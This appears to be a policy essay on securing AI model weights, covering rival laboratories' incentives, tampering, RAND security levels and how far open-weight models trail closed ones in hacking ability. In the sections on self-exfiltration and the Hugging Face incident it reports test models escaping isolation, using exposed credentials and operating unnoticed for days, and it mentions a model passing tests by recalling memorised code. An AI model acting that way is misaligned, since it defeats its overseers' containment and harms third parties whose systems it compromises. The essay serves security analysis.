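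Under both the American rule and the European code, a closed model that equals the best open one stays covered. Google's exception is broader because it can apply when two models are about equal. The official tests also have a weakness, because a model's capabilities cannot be ranked on a single scale. A closed model may be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens. If regulators judged "inferior" by overall performance, they could exempt such a model despite the capability that makes its weights dangerous.

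Neither exemption depends on how badly other companies guard closed models. A government can impose the same duty on every developer it regulates, so it has less reason to excuse one developer because another is careless. It still has to consider developers it can't regulate.

### Three equal laboratories

We can use a simple case to work out how much a rival's weak security should matter. Suppose three laboratories have equally capable models, and each has a 30% chance of having its weights stolen. Suppose also that the thefts are independent and that the first does all the harm, because further copies of an equal model add nothing. The chance that all three keep their weights is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chance of at least one theft is about 66%.

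One laboratory now improves its security and cuts its own risk to 5%. The chance of at least one theft becomes 1 − (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 53%. The laboratory has cut its own risk by 25 percentage points, but the risk to the public has fallen by only about 12. In general:

fall in the chance of at least one theft = (fall in this laboratory's risk) × (chance that no other equal model escapes)

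With two other laboratories at 30%, the last term is 0.49, so the public risk falls by about half the improvement. With nine others, the term is about 0.04, and the same improvement lowers the public risk by only one percentage point. Google's phrase "limited social utility" could describe either situation. How strong the argument is depends on how many other developers have an equal model and how poorly they protect it.

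If an equal model is already public, the last term is zero and none of the improvement counts. The full 25 points count when one laboratory is ahead of all the others, because there is no other equal model that could escape. Even closely matched companies are each in this position for a while after finishing a new model. The claim about rivals therefore fits a company's older models better than its newest one, which may still be unreleased.

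Changing the assumptions can raise or lower the estimated benefit of securing one company. If the same attacker could use one software flaw against all three companies, securing one would help less, because the attacker would take the model from another. If different attackers stole from different companies and each theft did separate harm, securing one would help more, because the full drop in expected thefts, from 0.9 to 0.65, would reduce harm.

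### When every laboratory waits

The benefit of better security grows as other laboratories improve theirs. In the same example, suppose one theft causes 100 units of harm and cutting a laboratory's risk to 5% costs 15 units. Each row of the table adds another secure laboratory, with figures rounded separately.

| Laboratories with a 5% risk | Chance of at least one theft | Expected harm prevented by the latest improvement |
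|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | – |
| One | 53% | 12 units |
| Two | 37% | 17 units |
| Three | 14% | 23 units |

The first company to act prevents 12 units of harm at a cost of 15, so acting alone looks like a mistake even to a company that cares about all the harm to the public. If all three companies act, they prevent about 51 units at a total cost of 45. Each company can correctly say that its security is not worth the cost while the others do nothing, and this remains true as long as they all wait.

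Google's test of matching other developers is circular in the same way. If three companies all stop at SL2, each can show that its security matches its peers', and the test gives none of them a reason to go higher. Google's condition for SL4, that the whole field must adopt it, doesn't make any company responsible for adopting it first.

Anthropic partly avoids this. It promises to match its competitors' overall risk reduction if it has strong evidence that all those with similarly advanced models can make a strong case for safety. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a single competitor's better protection if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do this. The first promise has no effect while every company waits for the others, but the second allows one company's improvement to spread.

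Any such promise depends on each company knowing how well the others protect their weights. Companies do not publish their security levels, and a detailed account of their defences would help attackers. An outside auditor could confirm that a company meets a level without revealing how. Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge the safety case of every relevant frontier developer, ideally under national regulation, and sees voluntary review by auditors and standards bodies as a shorter-term step.

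In the example, a regulator or auditor would not need to get all three companies to improve their security at once. After one has done so, the second can prevent 17 units of harm for 15, and the third can then prevent 23 for the same amount. Each then has reason to act if it counts harm to the public as its own and can trust that the others' improvements are real.

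## The case for protecting weights all the same

Someone who steals a model's weights gains complete control over the model, which most substitutes don't provide. The argument for discounting theft largely leaves this out, because it compares a stolen model with its substitutes mainly by capability. Other attackers want to do things that no substitute would help with, such as damaging a model that its owner still uses. Miles Brundage doubts that AI companies can keep most of their ideas secret, but he thinks they can protect their most important weights.

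### What only stolen weights provide

Customers can already use a closed model, but only under its developer's safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can bypass or remove those safeguards, and Google gives this as its reason for guarding the weights of models that people could badly misuse.

A thief also gets the exact model immediately, without having to train one. Because it is the same model that runs on the developer's servers, the thief can look for ways around its refusals in private and then use them against the hosted version.

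Open-weight models are the closest substitute for stolen weights because they give users just as much freedom. But developers may hold back a model that did badly in safety tests, or leave dangerous material out of the training data of a model they plan to release. A thief can take the model that was held back. If developers often make such choices, open-weight models will trail closed ones by more in dangerous capabilities than in ordinary ones, and a comparison of general ability will understate what a theft adds.

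Some models never reach the public in any form. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. Outsiders cannot query such a model, so they cannot distil or jailbreak it. Without the weights, a rival could only learn the ideas behind it and train a model of its own.

Brundage also mentions models trained on very sensitive data. Suppose an intelligence service downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on secret reports. The result may be no more capable in general than the public version, yet a thief could prompt it for information from the reports. A rule that exempts every closed model weaker than the best open one, as the American and European rules do, could exempt this model even though no public model can replace it.

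Models go out of date quickly, but this matters less to a thief planning an attack than to one selling access. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after its developer releases a better one. The theft adds to the danger until an equally dangerous open-weight model appears, and the thief may do the harm before then.

### Tampering with a model in use

An attacker who can change the weights on a company's servers can damage a model that the company and its customers rely on. The attacker might make the model slightly worse at its work, or train it to behave differently when a certain phrase appears. A published model of equal strength is no use to an attacker who wants to harm a particular company. It helps the company only as an emergency replacement after someone discovers the damage.

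Thiergart uses this point to explain why security would still matter if China caught up with the United States and published most of its models. She expects AI progress to speed up rapidly once AI systems do much of the research. If two countries were nearly level at that stage, each would have a strong incentive to sabotage the other's models. The victim might need days, weeks or months to recover, and Thiergart thinks even that delay could lose it the race permanently. Covert sabotage could also waste large amounts of computing time before anyone noticed it.

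There is a case for preventing tampering even without the very fast progress that Thiergart's scenario depends on. Any organisation that lets a model write its software or handle its money needs to know that nobody has altered the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, lists both sabotage and theft as immediate and serious risks of leaving data centres insecure.

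The risk of tampering justifies only some of the measures against theft, however. Keeping intruders out and restricting staff access help against both. Limiting outgoing data makes copying harder but does not stop an attacker from sending changes in. The owner can detect changes made after training by comparing the weights in use with a trusted record, but that check misses tampering during training. RAND (2024) excluded protection against alteration from its report on weights, so the report's five security levels do not directly measure it.

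A company could therefore accept that theft adds little and still spend money on preventing tampering. This is true even if it runs an open-weight model. Guarding its copy against theft is pointless because anyone can download the same files, but its customers would still suffer if someone altered that copy.

### Models that copy themselves out

In self-exfiltration, the model is the attacker. Google says its security measures for models that speed up AI research also protect against this. It adds that RAND's scale was not specifically designed for self-exfiltration but is the most useful reference available. The scale ranks attackers by money and staff, which a model lacks, but a model already runs inside the data centre and constantly sends data out in normal use.

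Thiergart therefore wants companies to treat AI models as a new type of insider threat. She doesn't believe any system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but strong containment could stop a model from copying itself out immediately, which would give people time to find a better solution.

An incident in July 2026 showed that models can break out of the limits their developer sets. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI, the models got around the isolation and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this.

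OpenAI's technical report dates the first warning signs to May, when agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used an internal software server to communicate with one another. They later exploited an unknown flaw in that server to leave the test environment. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reported that the agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials online and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. The incident is evidence that models can defeat isolation and act for days without their developer noticing, though not that a model has copied its own weights.

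An equally capable open-weight model would only partly reduce the concern about self-exfiltration. Anyone could already run that model without supervision, so an escaped model would add no new capability to the world. But the person who runs an open-weight model can normally switch it off. An escaped model has already got past its owner's controls, and perhaps nobody would know where it was running.

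### Why Brundage would guard weights rather than ideas

Brundage agrees with the security doomers about a large share of algorithmic secrets. He expects that protecting most ideas would cost too much, because people can carry them in their heads and pass them on in a sentence or two. He thinks weights are more realistic to protect because they are very large, few people need direct access to them, and engineers can restrict the traffic leaving a data centre.

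To show how large a model's weights are, he imagines someone writing them down at one per second. A trillion weights would take about 32,000 years. Computers are far faster, but a cable has a maximum speed, and its owner can set a lower one.

Almost everyone who uses a model, including most researchers at the company that made it, only needs to send it requests and receive answers. A well-designed interface can even let them fine-tune the model without being able to copy it. RAND makes the same argument and contrasts weights with the architecture, which many more employees need to know, and with training data, much of which comes from public websites or from sellers who also supply other customers.

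Brundage sketches a data centre that combines these advantages:

- Weights cannot leave the building unless several people approve the transfer.
- Equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only approved kinds of data, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual triggers a careful review.
- Guards protect the site, and nobody goes near the chips unless several other people know what they are doing and watch them.
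- Well-funded teams of testers repeatedly try to break in.

The company could tighten or relax these rules depending on how sensitive the model was.

A daily limit on outgoing data would help more with a model that has few users than with a popular public service. An answer of a thousand words takes up about six kilobytes, so two terabytes of weights are the size of roughly 330 million such answers. A research model with a few hundred users sends out far less than that each day, and the company could set a strict limit without disturbing anyone's work. A public service that gives hundreds of millions of long answers a day already sends out that much text, so a limit on total traffic would do little, and the company would also have to control what the traffic contained.

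Traffic limits are therefore most useful for models with few users, including the unreleased models for which the public has no substitute. Researchers sometimes need more than answers from such a model, for instance when they study or change its weights directly, and they would have to do that work inside the protected area.

Brundage cites nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys as evidence that strong security can succeed. Terrorists have never used a stolen nuclear weapon on an American city, even though armed forces have to keep the weapons ready for use. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities routinely protect private keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

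Cryptographic keys are the closer comparison, because people depend on them constantly. A key is tiny, so its size doesn't protect it. Its owner instead keeps it inside a device that uses the key on request but never reveals it. RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI models. These are harder to build, because a large model runs on many chips at once and its developer keeps changing the software around it.

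### Building the means before they are needed

Brundage values open release for some models, but he argues that some weights will always be worth protecting very well because they cost billions of dollars, contain sensitive data or perform sensitive tasks. Whether to develop the technology for this protection is a separate question from which models deserve it.

He applies this reasoning to the claim that DeepSeek had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning model o1 for a few million dollars. He argues that the claim, even if right, would concern only one model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had cost far more, and he expected DeepSeek itself to spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on later training runs. Similarly, he argues that distillation may be good enough for some purposes, but that attackers will probably still want the actual weights in some cases.

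Protecting weights is more urgent because RAND thought the strongest defences might take five years to put in place. If a company waits until it has a model that needs them, that model and its successors could go without adequate protection for all that time. Starting early may mean it has paid for protection it doesn't need if open-weight models catch up, but, like insurance, this can be worthwhile even if most of its models turn out to have close substitutes.

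Sharing the cost of weight security would make it easier to justify. Brundage compares weight security to single sign-on, which made employees' work easier and safer by letting them use one login for many services. He wants governments and charities to fund research and publish well-documented code for secure interfaces. He also wants more work on confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory while processing it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the data. In early 2025 this technology could not handle the largest models in commercial use.

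Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, has since published a paper with Anthropic on designing confidential systems for running models. RAND strongly recommended the technology for its two highest security levels. If such designs work at full scale, they will weaken the doomers' claim that good security must slow a company down, because staff could keep using a model without being able to copy it.

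### Doubts about stopping the strongest attackers

The 2024 report gives less reason for optimism about defending against leading states. RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A strong defence in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server could let an attacker get around an otherwise thorough system.

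RAND also warns that public cases probably understate what states can do. Most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and national security experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most sophisticated attacks.

The experts disagreed about the measures Brundage relies on. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impossible. Some considered limiting outgoing data extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called it ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic above suggests that each side could be right about a different kind of model.

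Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could cut the time it takes to send stolen weights over a network from months to days, although most of their experiments used small open-weight models. This makes size alone a weaker defence than Brundage assumed. It weakens his other two reasons less, because they depend on who can reach the weights and what the equipment lets through.

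RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that organisations could use proven technologies today to build facilities that meet SL5, the highest security level, if those facilities only run finished models. In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. The facilities would divide the system into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, which let information pass in one direction only. Engineers would also prove mathematically that critical components behave as intended.

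The new design has serious limits. Its connections are restricted, its software is fixed and few people can enter the building. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says detailed design and prototyping should begin now. It could suit a government model trained on secret data, but not a chatbot with millions of users and updates every few weeks.

Zuckerberg may be right that a leading state could steal the weights of a popular commercial service, but security is still worthwhile. RAND listed 38 attack methods in 2024 and thought eight were probably feasible only for state-level attackers. A company can stop many criminals and dishonest employees by defending against the other 30.

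Brundage aims to make stealing weights cost much more than training an equal model. This would deter a thief who can do either and wants the cheaper option, but it may be hard to achieve against a leading state. He notes that the cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant reportedly cost about a billion dollars and that training runs would soon cost more than that. Theft becomes more attractive as training becomes more expensive. RAND adds that a state that already has the tools and staff pays far less for one more operation than the operation's full cost suggests. A country that cannot buy enough advanced chips may be unable to train an equal model however much it spends.

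### What a thief can do with the weights

A shortage of chips also limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the top of RAND's 2024 estimate, a billion tokens (about 750 million words) would cost $5,000 and a trillion $5 million. These prices are for a thief who already has access to enough suitable chips.

This reply is strong for uses that need a great many answers, such as selling access to the public or running thousands of automated researchers. It is weaker for a single weapons project or a few well-chosen cyberattacks, which may need far fewer, and for theft by a state or company with large data centres. Export controls on chips reduce what some other states could gain from stealing a model.

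Another reply concerns AI research, which Google expects to speed up because of systems that integrate models with workflows, rather than because of the model alone. A model that helps Google's engineers works with their code, their tools for running experiments and their habits of checking results. A thief with only the weights benefits less, and Google cites this as a reason against security levels that would greatly slow innovation.

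How much this protects Google depends on the thief. A criminal gang has no AI research to speed up. A state with plenty of chips but no strong developer would have to build the missing tools and teams first. A leading rival already has its own and could use the stolen model after some adjustment. The reply also doesn't apply to someone who wants the model for fraud or hacking, because Google's research tools would be of little help there anyway.

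Google does not apply this reasoning to the model for which it recommends SL4, one that can replace any of its AI research teams. It argues that anyone with enough computing power might use such a model to quickly reach much more powerful capabilities. The model could probably also help a thief build the missing workflow.

The table rates both replies for different holders of a stolen or escaped model. A reply is strong if the constraint it describes would greatly reduce what that holder could do.

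| Holder of the weights | "You need hardware" | "You need the workflows" |
|---|---|---|
| Small criminal group | Strong for very large models, weaker for models that run on rented or desktop machines | Weak, because fraud and hacking do not depend on the owner's research tools |
| State with few advanced chips | Strong for mass use, weak for a single weapons or intelligence project | Fairly strong for AI research, weak for weapons and spying |
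| State with many chips but no leading developer | Weak | Fairly strong for AI research until it builds its own teams and tools |
| Leading rival developer | Weak | Weak, because it already has workflows of its own |
| Activist who publishes the weights | Weak, because other people supply the hardware | Depends on who downloads them |
| Model that copies itself out | Strong unless it can rent or break into enough machines | Fairly strong at first, weaker if it can do a research team's work alone |

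## How far open-weight models trail, and what a lead of months is worth

A thief gains whatever the stolen model can do beyond the best model anyone can download. The open-weight lag is that difference expressed in months, and most recent estimates put it between three and seven. The estimates differ because testers use different tasks and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

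### Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the last date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. It averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

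The measured lag depends on how Epoch defined "significantly." Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treated an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. An open-weight model can pass this test and still probably be the weaker of the two. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

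Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how the stricter rule works. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released on 18 November 2025. By that rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and the lag kept growing until a better open-weight model appeared.

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points. The rise to four months is small, and the two averages cover periods of very different length. Individual gaps vary much more. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

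A different index gives a similar general figure. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai published in June 2026, equalled a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

### Government tests of hacking ability

The most detailed public comparison of hacking skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways.

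First, AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that normally need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

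AISI then ran the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack without help. In one range, The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

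AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months combines these results, but it understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed on long attacks. V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

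AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap in hacking therefore narrowed while the general gap measured by Epoch widened slightly.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's American counterpart. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities, which agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. It also found the model similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

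The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts.

Newer figures are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting Epoch's work on the subject, puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities as of October 2026. It also gives a lag of about seven months on working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

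| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best available each day | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
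| CAISI, cyber, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

All these figures give the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model can match, but someone deciding whether to guard a new model needs a forecast of how long open-weight models will take to match it. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

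### How the choice of test changes the gap

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and two stronger closed models on the same benchmarks. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models is close to zero on some tests and very large on others. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
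| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public code | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Turning a known flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models. When every strong model scores close to 100, an open-weight model can appear to have caught up even if closed models are far ahead on harder problems.

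PortBench is the only private test in the table. CAISI wrote it and has not published it, so no developer could have trained a model on its questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on PortBench it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. This is one of two reasons Epoch AI gives why its four-month figure may be too low.

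Tests can also overstate the gap, because a tester who runs an open-weight model through an outside hosting company may get a degraded version of it. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

Remembering training data can also inflate a model's score. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen much of the original code in training, and what it remembered contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also drew on remembered code, so the scores are less reliable, but the gap between open and closed models is not necessarily different.

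In hacking, how far open-weight models trail depends heavily on which part of an attack the benchmark covers. Epoch AI points out that an attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit, a program that makes use of it. Sivesind reported in *Alert* in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted model at finding vulnerabilities, but it scored well under half as much at building exploits, according to CAISI's scores. Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 show the same pattern. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 84.5% to 83.8% on CyberGym, a test of detecting vulnerabilities, but lost by 54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench.

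A claim that an open-weight model "matches" a closed one is therefore useful only if readers know the task. For a thief who wants to break into computers, the relevant comparison is on complete attacks, where open-weight models have trailed by more.

### Cheaper models that fail more often

Lower prices partly make up for open-weight models' weaker performance. A full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

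Repeated attempts can compensate for a low success rate. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. If K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>), about the same as the best models' chance in a single attempt. The 10% estimate comes from only ten attempts, so the true rate could be quite different.

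This arithmetic fits the simulation better than a real company. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas nine failed break-ins at a real company could alert its security staff before the tenth. An attacker who doesn't care which company they hit can spread the attempts across many victims. If a thousand networks were as weak as the simulated one, an attacker who succeeded 10% of the time would still break into about a hundred of them. A spy who needs to break into one particular ministry gains much more from the more reliable model, and so has more reason to steal it.

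Repeated attempts also can't make up for a necessary skill that a model lacks. In CAISI's tests on 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved it in an average of 20 tasks.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Epoch's other reason for a larger true gap is that the index leaves out models without enough public test results. Closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, or to keep them from competitors.

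If a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally until releasing it in April, and an open-weight model catches up in August, the published lag is four months. But a thief who stole the model in January would have been seven months ahead of everyone relying on open-weight models. To correct the published figures, researchers would need to know when each company began using each model, and companies seldom disclose this. The correction could be large for developers that now hold models back for safety reasons, as OpenAI has done with the research model involved in the Hugging Face incident.

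Open-weight developers also test their models before releasing them, but the time this takes doesn't shorten a stolen model's lead. Outsiders can't download an open-weight model until its weights are public, and published estimates of the lag already include that wait.

The lag is also longer for people with modest hardware. The largest open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, but many individuals and small groups can't run them at home, and couldn't run a stolen model of that size either. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

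### From months to task length

Months are a poor measure of what a thief gains, because AI may improve a lot or a little in that time. One way to convert them uses the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, then:

closed model's horizon ÷ open-weight model's horizon = 2<sup>lag ÷ doubling time</sup>

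In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, if an open-weight model can reliably do tasks that take an expert one hour, a closed model four months ahead can do tasks that take about 1.8 hours, and one seven months ahead can do tasks that take about 2.8 hours.

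The answer is sensitive to the doubling time. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was eight months. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gave 5.7 months for models released since 2024. According to 4o4-ai, that study used seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped estimate the times for the new tasks. The study also estimated that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, lagged by 5.7 months, which is exactly one doubling. The last row of the table uses a hypothetical faster rate.

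| Doubling time | Factor for a 4-month lag | Factor for a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5.7 months | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The 4.7-month figure is already out of date. Help Net Security reports that newer models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded the projections AISI had based on it. On Epoch's own cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki.

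A jump like this makes a lead worth more than its length in months suggests. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about level with a five-month-old closed model on AISI's short tasks. If Mythos Preview was another seven months ahead of the trend, it led V4-Pro by roughly a year of ordinary progress. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different tests.

The amount of computing an attacker buys can matter as much as the model. In the study that agentlab-fun describes, GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the tasks that take experts 3.1 hours. When the researchers gave it up to ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. This 3.4-fold increase is larger than the advantage a seven-month lead provides at AISI's rate. If open-weight models gain as much from extra computing, someone with a large budget could make up much of the difference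 without stealing anything, though a thief with the same budget could use it to run the stolen model.

A model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily do twice the harm. If an attack has to pass 32 obstacles to reach a company's most valuable data, a model that stops at the 17th may get very little, while one that passes them all gets the data. A small lead can therefore matter a great deal when an attack is just beyond the open-weight model's reach, but it makes no difference when both models can complete the attack.

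### Patching software during the lead

A head start helps defenders most when it gives them time to remove the danger. AISI calls the lag preparation time for cyber defenders who have access to the strongest closed models. They can use those models to look for flaws and repair them before attackers have the same capability.

Anthropic used its lead in this way by giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a plan for AI developers, software companies, open-source maintainers and governments to find and repair flaws before people with later models find them.

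The best-documented result comes from Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. At the old rate of about 30 a month, that many fixes would have taken more than a year, far longer than the open-weight lag. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and much better techniques for directing them and filtering their results. A few months' lead is therefore worth much more to an organisation that has both access to the model and staff who know how to use it.

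This kind of head start depends on weight security. Suppose a restricted model can find 400 flaws in a program and the maintainers fix 100 a month. They will have fixed all of them if an equally good open-weight model arrives after four months, but 300 will remain if someone steals the restricted model after one month.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, between four and five months after Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared, and it came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that when Anthropic tested both models on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours caution about open release, so it has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but the comparison also makes its own restricted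 model look less exceptional.

A month earlier, Kimi K3 had produced no exploits of this kind in 41 attempts. At GLM-5.3's success rate, it would have produced about five. The testers and their methods differed, but the results suggest that one release can close much of a gap that seemed wide a few weeks before. The lag on complete, multistage attacks may be longer. GLM-5.3 finished three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, and Irregular had first seen closed models begin this progression with GPT-5.2, about eight months earlier.

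### Fixes that reach users too late

A patch protects people only once they install it, and attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview was given 18 recent Firefox patches and built eight working exploits on its own. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows, it produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

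In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had written one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly, but the changed code can be enough for an attacker.

The head start is worth least for equipment that its owners rarely update. In Anthropic's tests, researchers using GLM-5.3 found exploitable flaws in the software that runs wireless hardware, graphics hardware and networked devices. Owners may keep such equipment for years without installing a fix. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, makes a similar point about institutions, saying that a ransomware gang can change its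 tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

Even so, the head start has value. On a personal blog, the programmer jyn worries that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash lets almost anyone run attacks continuously and cheaply. But jyn also credits Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, with doing a lot of good before that capability became public. A theft during those months would have reduced that benefit.

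### Why a short lead helps less in biology

None of the lags above measures how well a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. In a CAISI test, GLM-5.2 answered far more sensitive biological questions than American models did. The test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

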